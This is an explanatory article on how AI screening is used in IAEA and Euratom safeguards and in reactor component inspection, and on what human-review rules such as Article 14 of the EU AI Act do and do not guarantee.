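# Human Review of AI in Nuclear Safeguards and Reactor Inspection: What It Guarantees and Where It Fails

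## What do nuclear inspectors check, and where does AI help them?

Nuclear inspection involves two jobs. Safeguards inspectors verify that states use nuclear material and facilities only as declared and for peaceful purposes, so that no uranium or plutonium is diverted from civil programmes to weapons. Safety inspectors check that a nuclear plant and its components are fit to run. In both jobs, people now have more images, sensor readings and text than they can study with equal care, and organisations have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to select what a person will examine. They usually add that a human keeps the final decision. How much this guarantees depends on what the inspector is looking for and how much of the evidence the inspector sees.

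### Safeguards, from declaration to conclusion

The main safeguards body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. In the European Union, inspectors from the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) run a regional system alongside it. Most of the IAEA's authority comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks on all their peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025.

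The process starts with reports from the state. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must first list all its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and then report every change to that inventory. Whenever a plant takes stock, the state also sends a material balance, which compares the opening stock, adjusted for recorded additions and removals, with what is physically there. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". In plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, such as powders and solutions, measurement error alone can produce a difference, so inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than error can explain.

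Inspectors then visit the site, where they compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, check serial numbers and measure a sample of the material. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does not lock it. Some seals have battery-powered electronics that log each opening, while others are single-use and have unique markings that an inspector can check. Cameras record the places where material could move. If the seal is intact and the images show no unexplained movement, the agency has what it calls continuity of knowledge and has less need to remeasure the material.

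Inspectors follow up any inconsistency between records, reports and observations, which is called a discrepancy. A serious discrepancy, or evidence of tampering with a camera, may become an anomaly, which is an unusual condition that might result from diversion. An anomaly in the camera record does not prove that anything is missing, so inspectors settle the question by verifying the material itself. If an image reviewer raises a false alarm, questions and perhaps another measurement will usually clear it up. Missing an event is much more serious because it prompts no follow-up, and only some other check can reveal it.

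Finally, a group of IAEA staff evaluates everything the agency knows about a state, internal committees review the findings, and the agency draws a yearly conclusion. For 2024, it drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For most of the others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The 15 states without a conclusion had an old form of agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material, which the agency considers too weak to support any conclusion.

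The agency's effort to check all nuclear material, rather than only declared material, grew out of earlier failures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how the earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The Additional Protocol, adopted in response in 1997, gives the agency more information and access to more places. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, though violations that nobody has discovered would not appear in that record. To find undeclared sites, the agency now also studies satellite images, trade records and scientific papers, which is why it has so much to read.

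Safeguards inspectors, unlike most people who screen images for a living, have to allow for someone trying to deceive them. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes tampering with its cameras, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection. A state that wanted to divert material would have good reason to make the diversion look like ordinary work.

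### How much, how soon and how surely

The IAEA measures diversion in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level.

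Inspectors also have to detect diverted material in time. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything prepared would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium or high enriched uranium metal into weapon components, one to three months if it started from irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months from low enriched uranium. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives goals of detection within one month for unirradiated material that is directly usable in a weapon, three months for irradiated material of that kind, and one year for the rest. The agency may set longer goals for states where it has found no sign of undeclared activities.

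These goals are still in force. After the Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency withdrew its inspectors. On 30 July it reminded Iran that the goal for high enriched uranium was one month and that verification was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The stock included an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60% enrichment, that amount holds about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By mid-November the agency had gone five months without access to the stock, and better image review would not have made up for that.

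Nobody can measure everything, so the third quantity is a probability. Detection probability is the chance that the whole inspection process finds a relevant event or flaw if there is one. In sampling, the IAEA builds it from two parts: the chance that the sample includes at least one falsified item, and the chance that the measurement recognises such an item as false. The agency plans for a level of 20%, 50% or 90%, and works out the sample size with the formula

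n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the chance of non-detection that the agency accepts, and D is the smallest number of items a diverter would have to falsify to obtain the target amount. If a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, someone must empty at least four to remove 8 kg. For a 90% chance of detecting this, the inspector has to check 44 containers. A 50% chance requires checking 16, and a 20% chance requires six.

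Those percentages assume a perfect measurement. If the instrument recognised a falsified container only half the time, the inspector who checked 44 containers would have a detection probability of about 63%. The IAEA says the detection probability it achieves can differ from the one it selects, because the result also depends on how well the method identifies a defect.

Checking pictures, like checking containers, has two parts. A camera must record the event, and then a person or software must pick out the right image and recognise what it shows. AI screening changes which images a person sees, so human review can improve recognition only among those images.

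### Safety inspection of reactor components

Safety inspection differs from safeguards because it looks for defects, such as cracks in pipes, that nobody is assumed to be hiding, though this does not always make it easier. The plant's operator has primary responsibility. Its own staff or, very often, specialist contractors examine welds, pipes and vessels, mostly while the reactor is shut down for refuelling. The regulator sets the requirements, reviews the methods and results, and can keep a plant from running, but it does not normally carry out the examinations itself. In some countries an independent inspection body stands between the operator and the regulator.

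Much of this work is non-destructive examination (NDE), or looking for flaws without damaging the part. In ultrasonic examination, a probe sends pulses into the metal and records the echoes. An analyst must then distinguish the echo of a crack from echoes caused by the shape and grain of a flawless weld. Before a method goes into use, the method and the people who use it must generally pass a qualification, often a formal test on samples with hidden flaws. A partial counterpart in safeguards is equipment authorisation, in which the IAEA makes sure that an instrument meets the requirements of verification.

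In both safeguards and reactor inspection, analysts search through long stretches of uneventful data to find the few important parts, and this is the similarity that matters for AI.

### The workload

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and verified more than 24,000 seals. It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. These totals come from a video shown at the opening of the agency's safeguards symposium in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

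Some parts of this workload have grown faster than others. The agency acquired 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The 2025 figure is five times that of 2017. Field verifications, by contrast, already numbered more than 3,000 in 2024. The number of cameras has barely changed either. It was over 1,300 in 2021, according to *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, an article for the IAEA by Wagman and Nicula-Golovei. But cameras run around the clock, and together 1,400 of them run for about 12 million hours a year. Several camera systems usually operate at once, and inspectors have to review what they record.

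The tasks inspectors themselves find hard are less well documented. For *Hey Inspecta!* (2021), Smartt, Gastelum and colleagues interviewed eight people, a mix of former IAEA inspectors and experts in plant operation and material control, about the tasks they considered most difficult, tedious or open to human error. The tasks named by more than one interviewee included surveillance review, applying and checking seals, and the annual-style stocktaking in which inspectors check items against serial numbers. Several complaints were about copying down information, which is awkward in protective clothing or when bent over a pool, and about combining results from many separate activities.

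The most vivid example from the interviews was the check on spent fuel. One inspector stands on a bridge above the storage pool and looks through a device that shows the faint blue Cherenkov glow of irradiated fuel. The inspector judges by eye whether each position holds spent fuel and reads the result aloud, and a colleague writes it on a map. Tired eyes, repetition and transcription slips can all lead to errors. The eight interviews are good evidence of where attention flags, but they cannot establish how often such errors happen. The interviewers, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, were also looking for tasks to give to a digital assistant they were designing.

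### Where AI comes in

Among safeguards tasks, surveillance review is where AI has come closest to routine use by inspectors. Euratom and the IAEA have both worked on software that picks out the images worth reviewing. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei describe AI as the basis for the next generation of the agency's review programs, and the 2022 glossary already lists one called Next Generation Surveillance Review. In reactor safety, AI has screened ultrasonic data during actual inspections. The IAEA also uses commercial security products that contain AI to deal with cyberthreats and equipment tampering, but this use has little to do with an inspector's judgement.

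It is less clear how much inspectors use AI to analyse satellite images. The basic technique is change detection, in which software compares two pictures of the same site, pixel by pixel or object by object, and marks the differences. Parada and colleagues write that the IAEA uses machine learning to help process such imagery, but they also list this among the achievable "near-term" applications, which suggests partial use at most. They stress the shortage of labelled examples as an obstacle. There are few historical cases of secret nuclear construction, and experts have to annotate each image by hand before a model can learn from it. A state could also use AI to forge an image.

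The agency has a working system that collects open-source documents from the web for analysts to review and tag. It has prototyped additions that rank new documents by likely relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. In the Oak Ridge report of October 2024, the use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, was still a proposal. Parada and colleagues suggested having the program retrieve passages from the agency's own library and give them to the model along with the question, which reduces invented answers but does not eliminate them.

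Field assistants were further from deployment. In 2021, Sandia's Inspecta was a design concept for a system that would read seal numbers, compare images of seals and take dictation. A floating robot that photographs the Cherenkov glow had completed its first successful field test by 2022 but still needed authorisation.

Plant operators have more possible uses for AI, from predicting equipment failure to advising control-room staff. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, traces such ideas back to the 1990s, but most applications so far suit only specific, detailed scenarios. The Authority describes its own steps with AI as small.

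### Misses, false alarms and the people who check

A false negative, or miss, is a relevant event or flaw that the model or the person fails to report. For example, a fuel cask leaves the pond and nobody marks the image, or a crack is recorded as a normal weld echo. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless item reported as relevant, such as a maintenance crane mistaken for a cask transfer. Making a system more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. In its accounting tests, the IAEA fixes the false alarm probability in advance, generally at a small value such as 1%, to limit how many discrepancies its staff must investigate.

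Even a 1% false-positive rate can be high when the base rate, the share of all items that are relevant, is low. In an invented example, 10 of 100,000 surveillance images show an undeclared movement, and a model flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. The inspector receives about 1,009 flagged images, of which nine are relevant, so more than 99% of the flags are false. The tenth relevant image is among the nearly 99,000 that the model didn't flag.

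A human in the loop must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop can step in while supervising a system that acts by itself. For example, the IAEA glossary describes a system that automatically matches an operator's declarations with sensor data, then notifies the operator that an often irreversible step, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel, may go ahead. An inspector would be in the loop if each notification needed the inspector's approval, and on the loop if notifications went out unless the inspector stopped them. In the second case, a moment's inattention would let the weld proceed.

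Either arrangement works only if the person really checks. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can cause an omission error, as when an ultrasonic analyst passes over a visible crack echo because the software did not mark it. It can also cause a commission error, as when the software labels a harmless echo as a crack and the analyst reports it without looking at the signal. Complacency is checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. An inspector whose review software has flagged only cranes and cleaning crews for two years may start to click through the flagged images faster and miss one that shows a cask.

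## Who must decide, according to the rules?

A rule that a human must decide secures formal authority, meaning that only a person may take the decision or let it take effect. An inspector who clicks through flagged images without really looking still complies with it. A good rule may also secure accountability, so that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain the decision and answer for it if it is wrong. It is harder for a rule to secure error detection, where the reviewer catches the software's mistakes. This depends on how people perform, and a rule can at most require evidence that they perform well. Official documents on nuclear AI provide strongly for authority, unevenly for accountability and, in most cases, only weakly for error detection.

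### What the IAEA has promised in safeguards

The clearest official statement about safeguards came from a workshop in Vienna in January 2025, where 30 outside experts from universities, research institutes, governments and companies spent three days advising the IAEA's Department of Safeguards on AI. The department's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, credits AI with gains in sorting open-source information and reviewing surveillance footage, but says that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". Its list of considerations specific to safeguards includes human control of the processes and of the resulting findings and conclusions.

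"Cannot" here could mean either that AI lacks the ability or that the department forbids it. The participants' general remarks suggest they meant ability. They said that AI generates patterns from data without reasoning, and that invented answers are inevitable with today's language models. But a limit based on inability weakens as the software improves, and the participants themselves expected AI to move from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally autonomous agent. A prohibition would need a different justification and a binding document. The summary is not binding, since its disclaimer says that its views are the responsibility of the participants.

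Even if the sentence were a prohibition, it would not cover software that ranks ten thousand documents by relevance or leaves an image unflagged, because neither recommends a conclusion. Both still affect which evidence reaches the evaluation group and the review committees.

The department said the workshop would inform its internal policies and guidelines on AI. A year later, in the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), it announced an initiative called SGAi, which is to find uses for AI, deploy it, and ensure responsible use "through policies, procedures and governance". The policies do not appear to be public. SGAi's main aim is efficiency, which the department expects to improve effectiveness, and the department describes a growing workload and strained budgets. This gives it an incentive not to make inspectors open many of the images that AI screens out, because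 much of the saving comes from leaving those images unopened.

The 2026 document also lists what the department wants from member states and other partners. One of its 17 top priorities is better staff knowledge of information technology, including AI. The department also asks, at a lower priority, for statistical methods to assess the detection probability that verification achieves, but it does not link this request to AI. If it applied such methods to AI-screened footage, it would learn more about the value of human review than it could from any promise of human control.

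The safeguards symposium of November 2026 was an obvious occasion to say more, since the IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026) listed "operational oversight and lifecycle management of AI tools" among the planned topics, under the theme of resilience and alongside risk management and information security. In the opening remarks that Xinhua reported, Massimo Aparo, who heads the department, spoke about innovation, resilience and cooperation with industry, but did not address who decides when inspectors use AI.

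Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has stated the principle in its broadest form. РИА Новости's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026) reports that when an interviewer from a Russian state news agency asked him in July 2026 whether he would use AI in office, he said he would, but that the final decision must remain with a human. He was speaking about leadership in general and did not specify how much of a week's footage an inspector should review.

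### Why an accused state needs a finding it can contest

The consequences of a finding are a better argument for human control than the current weaknesses of AI. Under the IAEA's Statute, its founding text, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board can take the matter to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions may follow. The Statute therefore already gives a human, the inspector, the task of making the accusation.

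INFCIRC/153, the model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, gives the accused state some protection. When the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to supply reassurance. The model provides for arbitration of most disputes about an agreement, but not of disputes over such a finding. A state therefore has little hope of overturning the finding, and its best chance is to answer the evidence while the Board is still considering it.

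A state needs reasons it can address in order to answer evidence. Suppose an inspector claims that an image shows an undeclared cask leaving a fuel pond. The state can produce the work order for that day, point to a second camera, or invite the agency to measure the fuel. Board members can ask how the inspector ruled out maintenance work. If the agency offered only a model's score of 0.93, the state would have nothing specific to rebut. The agency might also refuse to disclose how the model produced the score, because a diverter could use those details to evade detection. When a person has to make the finding, someone must turn the score into claims about material, places and times, and then defend them.

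A state cannot effectively contest a finding if the evidence stays hidden, even if a human wrote the finding. The IAEA had this problem long before it used AI. In a May 2008 report on alleged weapons-related studies in Iran, the agency said it had received much of the information only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. Iran dismissed the material as fabricated and complained that it could not examine the originals. Experienced people had assessed the documents, but that did little for a government that wanted to see them. An inspector who signs a finding based on a score he or she cannot explain would leave the accused state in much the same position.

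The right to contest also protects a state only against a false accusation, which would be a commission error by the reviewer. If the software and the inspector both miss a diversion, there is no accusation to contest, and the states that rely on the agency's conclusion, including the diverter's neighbours, would be falsely reassured. Human accountability for positive findings is worth having, but it does not reduce the risk of an omission error.

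### Nuclear power plants and the shrinking human role

The IAEA's published advice for power plants allows the human role to shrink over time. *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a technical report of September 2025, presents expert opinion rather than a consensus of member states. It distinguishes systems with a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. It advises developers to decide the level of oversight at the start of a project and to match it to the risk. It warns that too much autonomy may have unintended consequences and that too much oversight can hinder the benefits.

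They also describe a possible path to full autonomy. A system would first make recommendations to a human operator while traditional operations continued in parallel. With experience it would take on more responsibility under supervision, and if it did well it could then run by itself. The plant would document this plan and specify how to measure performance at each level of oversight. Human oversight can therefore be a trial period here, whereas the IAEA presents human control in safeguards as something to maintain.

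The contributors address error detection more directly than most rule-makers do. They write that a person who is meant to be a backstop but accepts every recommendation is not serving as one. They therefore want any evaluation of the AI to consider the user's performance too. Operators should have enough training to judge both the physical plant and the software, and should know what to monitor and when and how to step in.

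That advice is hard to reconcile with the path to autonomy. In a hypothetical case, an analyst accepts 998 of a system's 1,000 recommendations. The software may be excellent, or the analyst may have stopped checking after the first month, and the acceptance rate would be the same. If the plant treats that rate as success and grants the system more autonomy, it may be doing so because the analyst stopped checking. To distinguish the two cases, the plant needs answers that do not depend on the analyst's response to the AI. Running traditional operations in parallel can provide them, as long as the people doing the traditional work do not see the AI's output first.

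Regulators have published principles and plans but few requirements. The IAEA report describes regulatory requirements for AI in nuclear activities as "nascent", although Sweden has approved an AI inspection method. In 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) jointly published a paper of principles. According to the IAEA, the paper covers human and organisational factors, existing engineering principles for safety and security systems, the architecture and life cycle of AI, and documentation. The regulators describe their countries' differing regulatory philosophies and list points to consider, but they do not set a common rule for who must review what.

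The NRC has a strategic plan for AI that runs to 2027. Its goals include being ready to decide on applications that involve AI, training its workforce and building experience through use cases. The agency has also planned to assess whether its existing regulations suit AI, and its staff have looked at uses of AI in their own licensing and oversight work. The plan sorts AI by who makes the decision, from a machine that assists a human to one that decides with no human intervention. AI screening of ultrasonic data appears to have little autonomy on this scale because an analyst still judges every flagged signal, but the machine in effect decides alone on the signals it doesn't flag.

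Britain's ONR has preferred to practise on mock cases. With the Environment Agency, it ran a regulatory sandbox in which regulators and developers worked through mock safety, security and environment cases for two AI applications. The resulting report recommends deploying AI gradually, paying attention to human factors and the limits of training data, and developing a safety culture for AI to complement the conventional one. It also recommends considering whether principles-based regulation would better suit the variety of applications. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency has since taken up the approach internationally. Its first exercise dealt with AI in the real-time monitoring of nuclear power plants, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

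None of this settles how much inspection data a qualified person has to examine. Accountability is clearer, because the operator has primary responsibility for safety whether or not it uses AI. If an AI tool and a contractor's analyst both miss a crack, the operator still has to answer to the regulator.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on human oversight. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by listing uses and products. The provider, the company or body that develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard,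 override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Under a separate article, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 also names automation bias, which legislation rarely does. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of it. This duty is weak, because a paragraph in the manual and an hour of training might satisfy it, and an overseer who knows about the bias can still succumb to it. The provider also controls only part of the problem, since the organisation using the system determines staffing, time pressure and the number of cases per shift.

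*Article 14* sets one stricter rule, for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and those are among the most consequential uses. Both people start from the match that the system has proposed, so the check is not a blind double reading. It can stop a false match, but it cannot catch a wanted person whom the system fails to recognise, because there is then no identification to verify.

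These duties do not yet apply. Most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. An annotated online copy of *Article 14* gives 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law.

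It is doubtful that the article will apply to nuclear inspection at all, and the answer differs between safety and safeguards. Annex III does not mention nuclear inspection, but it does include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. A system that monitors a running reactor for faults might qualify. The case is weaker for software that analyses ultrasonic data while the reactor is shut down. Its provider could argue that the tool only prepares an assessment made by a person, which is one of the Act's grounds for exempting a listed use. The article's application through product law is also limited, because the EU directive on pressure equipment excludes items designed specifically for nuclear use whose failure could release radioactivity.

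Euratom's safeguards inspectors work for the European Commission, and the Act applies to EU bodies that use AI. But Annex III does not list the verification of nuclear material, and software that tracks casks does not identify people, so Article 14 most likely does not cover Euratom's surveillance review. The IAEA is an international organisation with its own legal immunities, and it answers to its member states, not to EU regulators. Both bodies could adopt Article 14's standards voluntarily.

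### Two criticisms of oversight rules, and the replies

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that the available research suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies require, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and correct it in the wrong places. In his view, the policies therefore give a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed tool by pointing to the human who makes the final decision, and both the agency and the vendor escape scrutiny of the tool itself.

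In nuclear inspection, that would mean approving a tool with a poor record on rare flaws because "the analyst decides". Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and reject it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, however, protects the reputation of the technical system. After an accident, the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had very limited control over what happened.

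One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped. The operators took a light in the control room to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. "Operator error" accurately described part of this, but it drew attention away from the design of the panel. An analyst who signs an inspection report after AI screening could be blamed in the same way if a crack later turns up in data that the software never flagged.

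The most obvious reply to Green is that removing the human would not repair a flawed tool, and would take away the person who can refuse an output. That person matters to an accused state even if he or she catches few errors. Green can accept much of this, since he objects to relying on untested oversight and does not argue for full automation. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes the weakness of overseers as a reason to build better institutions around them. He borrows from the ways democracies limit officials, such as collective decisions, fixed terms and duties to give reasons.

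Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Article 14 is strongest on power. AI screening can limit access to the facts, and authority to override the software doesn't help with images the reviewer never sees.

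Nuclear law partly addresses Elish's warning. Because the operating organisation bears prime responsibility for safety, the regulator can act without first finding an analyst at fault. But a company can still blame its contractor, and the contractor can still blame the person on the night shift. It would be fairer to match responsibility to control, so that analysts answer for the signals they examined, and whoever chose the software and set its threshold answers for what it left out. Removing the human altogether would create what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap" in 2004, where a learning system does harm and nobody had enough control over it to be fairly held responsible.

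Green's demand for evidence is easier to meet in reactor inspection than in the government work he studied. When a court uses an algorithm to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released. In reactor inspection, an examiner who knows where the cracks in a test block are can score the software and the analyst together. Evidence is harder to get in safeguards because there are few known diversions to test against. Staged cask movements can provide some, but they only measure how well reviewers handle tricks that the testers thought of.

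## What does an inspector still see after AI has screened the surveillance images?

After AI screens the surveillance images, an inspector mostly sees a short list of events that the software selected. In an example from the EU, the software cut six months of events from 700 to 11, and nobody has to open the other 689. Whether the inspector misses anything important depends on how the software chose the 11. The developers have publicised the time saved much more than how often the software misses events.

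### From the camera to a finding

Surveillance cameras in nuclear plants record images between inspections. Some send them over a data link to the IAEA's headquarters or regional offices, and inspectors collect the rest at the plant. Euratom's inspectors review images in Luxembourg. A reviewer looks for movements of nuclear material, or of equipment that could carry it, and compares them with the operator's declarations. If a cask leaves the fuel pond on a different day from the one declared, the inspector has a discrepancy to follow up.

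Most relevant images therefore show ordinary work. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, develops review software for Euratom and the IAEA. It calls an image "safeguards-relevant" if it shows either an expected operation or an irregular one, and says that less than 0.01% of images are relevant. A camera that took one picture a minute would record about 263,000 in six months, of which at most about 26 would be relevant. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021) reports that inspectors at some facilities needed several person-days on average to review one month of video.

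The recording equipment rarely fails. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts the availability of the agency's surveillance systems, electronic seals and other monitoring equipment above 99.9%, based on the number of failures relative to uses. The report gives no comparable figure for how often the agency's reviewers recognise what the images show, which is the step that AI changes.

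### Scene changes inside a box

The older way to narrow down the images is scene-change detection. The inspector marks an area of interest on the camera's view, such as the edge of the pond where casks come out. The software then compares successive images and reports an event if enough of that area has changed. A simple version measures the change by counting the pixels whose brightness changed by more than a set amount.

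Software like this detects changes in an image but does not identify what changed. A worker walking past, a lamp coming on or a crane with an empty hook can alter as many pixels as a cask does, so the inspector gets many false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce them, but the software might then miss a small or partly hidden object.

The area of interest also excludes whatever happens elsewhere in the picture. The JRC acknowledges that this filtering can work for regular processes but not for irregular ones, which may take place outside the expected areas. A diverter who knew where inspectors expected casks would have reason to use another route. *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries* (2015) also points out that whoever marks the area needs specific knowledge of the process.

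The evaluation concerned VideoZoom, a JRC tool that doesn't use an area of interest. It detects changes across the whole image and, because there are too many to view one by one, summarizes them in chronological order on a storyboard. Four layers show progressively more detail, and the last plays the original images. The reviewer zooms in on whatever might matter and skips the rest. A group of IAEA inspectors tried the tool on a benchmark set of reviews, and the results were promising for both finding relevant events and efficiency. With VideoZoom, a person still decides what to skip, though only from a rough summary, whereas the newer AI tools make that first selection themselves.

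### How the Next Generation Model Trainer learns what to flag

*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes the JRC's current tool, the Next Generation Model Trainer (NGMT), which lets inspectors train their own models. Each camera and area of interest gets a separate model because the objects and activities that matter vary so much between facilities. Ready-made models for these objects don't exist, and labelling images takes a long time. *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the approach, explains that the inspectorates can't pay an outside company to do the labelling because the images are too sensitive. Inspectors therefore label images as part of the review.

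Each model has two parts. The first is a pretrained vision model, which has already learned general visual features from other pictures and converts each new image into a list of numbers, x. The second is a small classifier, trained for that one task, which turns the list into a yes or no. In its simplest form, such a classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

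p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The software flags the image if p reaches a chosen threshold. Training sets only w and b, so it needs far fewer labelled images than training a whole vision model.

NGMT further reduces labelling through active learning and label propagation. In active learning, the software selects the images whose labels would improve it most, often those with scores close to the threshold, for the inspector to label. Label propagation copies a label to similar images, so a single "yes" might cover a whole sequence of a cask crossing the floor.

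Both techniques have drawbacks. A wrong label can spread to similar images, and software that mostly selects uncertain images for labelling may never select one that it has confidently misclassified. Suppose that every "yes" example from a camera shows the plant's white transfer cask. A grey drum might then score 0.02, and the inspector might never see it. Scene-change detection would probably have reported the drum if it crossed the area of interest, because the pixels changed. The newer method removes false alarms by learning which changes to ignore, and it may learn to ignore some that matter. Each model also still covers only a chosen area, so it can miss activity outside that area, as scene-change detection does.

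The 2026 paper, published in the bulletin of ESARDA, the European association for safeguards research, presents a validation campaign at the inspectorates. Its abstract gives no figures for test-set size, misses or false alarms. The Joint Research Centre's announcement a day later, *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), also omits them but describes quick initial training on limited data, followed by lengthy testing with the inspectors.

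The make-up of the test set matters as much as its size. If pictures of the same cask movement appear in both the training set and the test set, a model can score well just by recognising that movement. A fairer test would use images from later months than the training images. Inspectors would also have to repeat the test whenever the view changed, such as when the operator bought a different cask or someone replaced the camera. Camera changes are a practical concern because the IAEA has nearly finished replacing a whole generation of cameras.

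### The IAEA's models for spent-fuel casks

The IAEA's own system started with a narrower task, following casks of spent fuel at CANDU reactors. These Canadian-designed reactors refuel while running, and their operators move older fuel from the ponds to dry storage in casks. Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) report in *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* that reviewing images of these transfers is especially burdensome. They trained convolutional neural networks, a common type of image-recognition model, to identify the movements.

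Dedicated servers automatically run the models on images transmitted by the cameras. The results go into Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR), the program inspectors use to view the images. NGSR flags the events and can create a report template prefilled from a list of predefined activities. The servers run the models in advance because inspectors might otherwise wait a long time for them to run inside NGSR. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) aims to solve this problem.

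An inspector who starts with a blank page has to look at the images and write down what happened. With a prefilled report, the inspector may instead check an entry that already records a cask leaving the pond at 10:40. This is quicker, and the entry may well be right, but an activity outside the predefined list has no entry to check. Thomas and colleagues call NGSR a decision support tool and leave the interpretation to inspectors. How well this protects against errors depends on whether people notice when software is wrong, which researchers have studied in other fields.

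In the 2024 tests, the models were far more accurate than the usual motion detection, though the abstract gives no number. The 92.9% sometimes quoted for the project comes from a 2021 prototype and is now out of date. Thomas and colleagues annotated 2,384 images from 23 cameras at five facilities, trained a YOLOv3 model on about 1,900 of them, and tested it on the other 475. The 92.9% is a mean average precision, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects that the model finds) over a range of thresholds. It isn't the share of casks the model found, and it doesn't give the miss rate at the threshold an inspector would use. Because the team chose the test images at random, many probably came from the same cameras as the training images, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a new facility.

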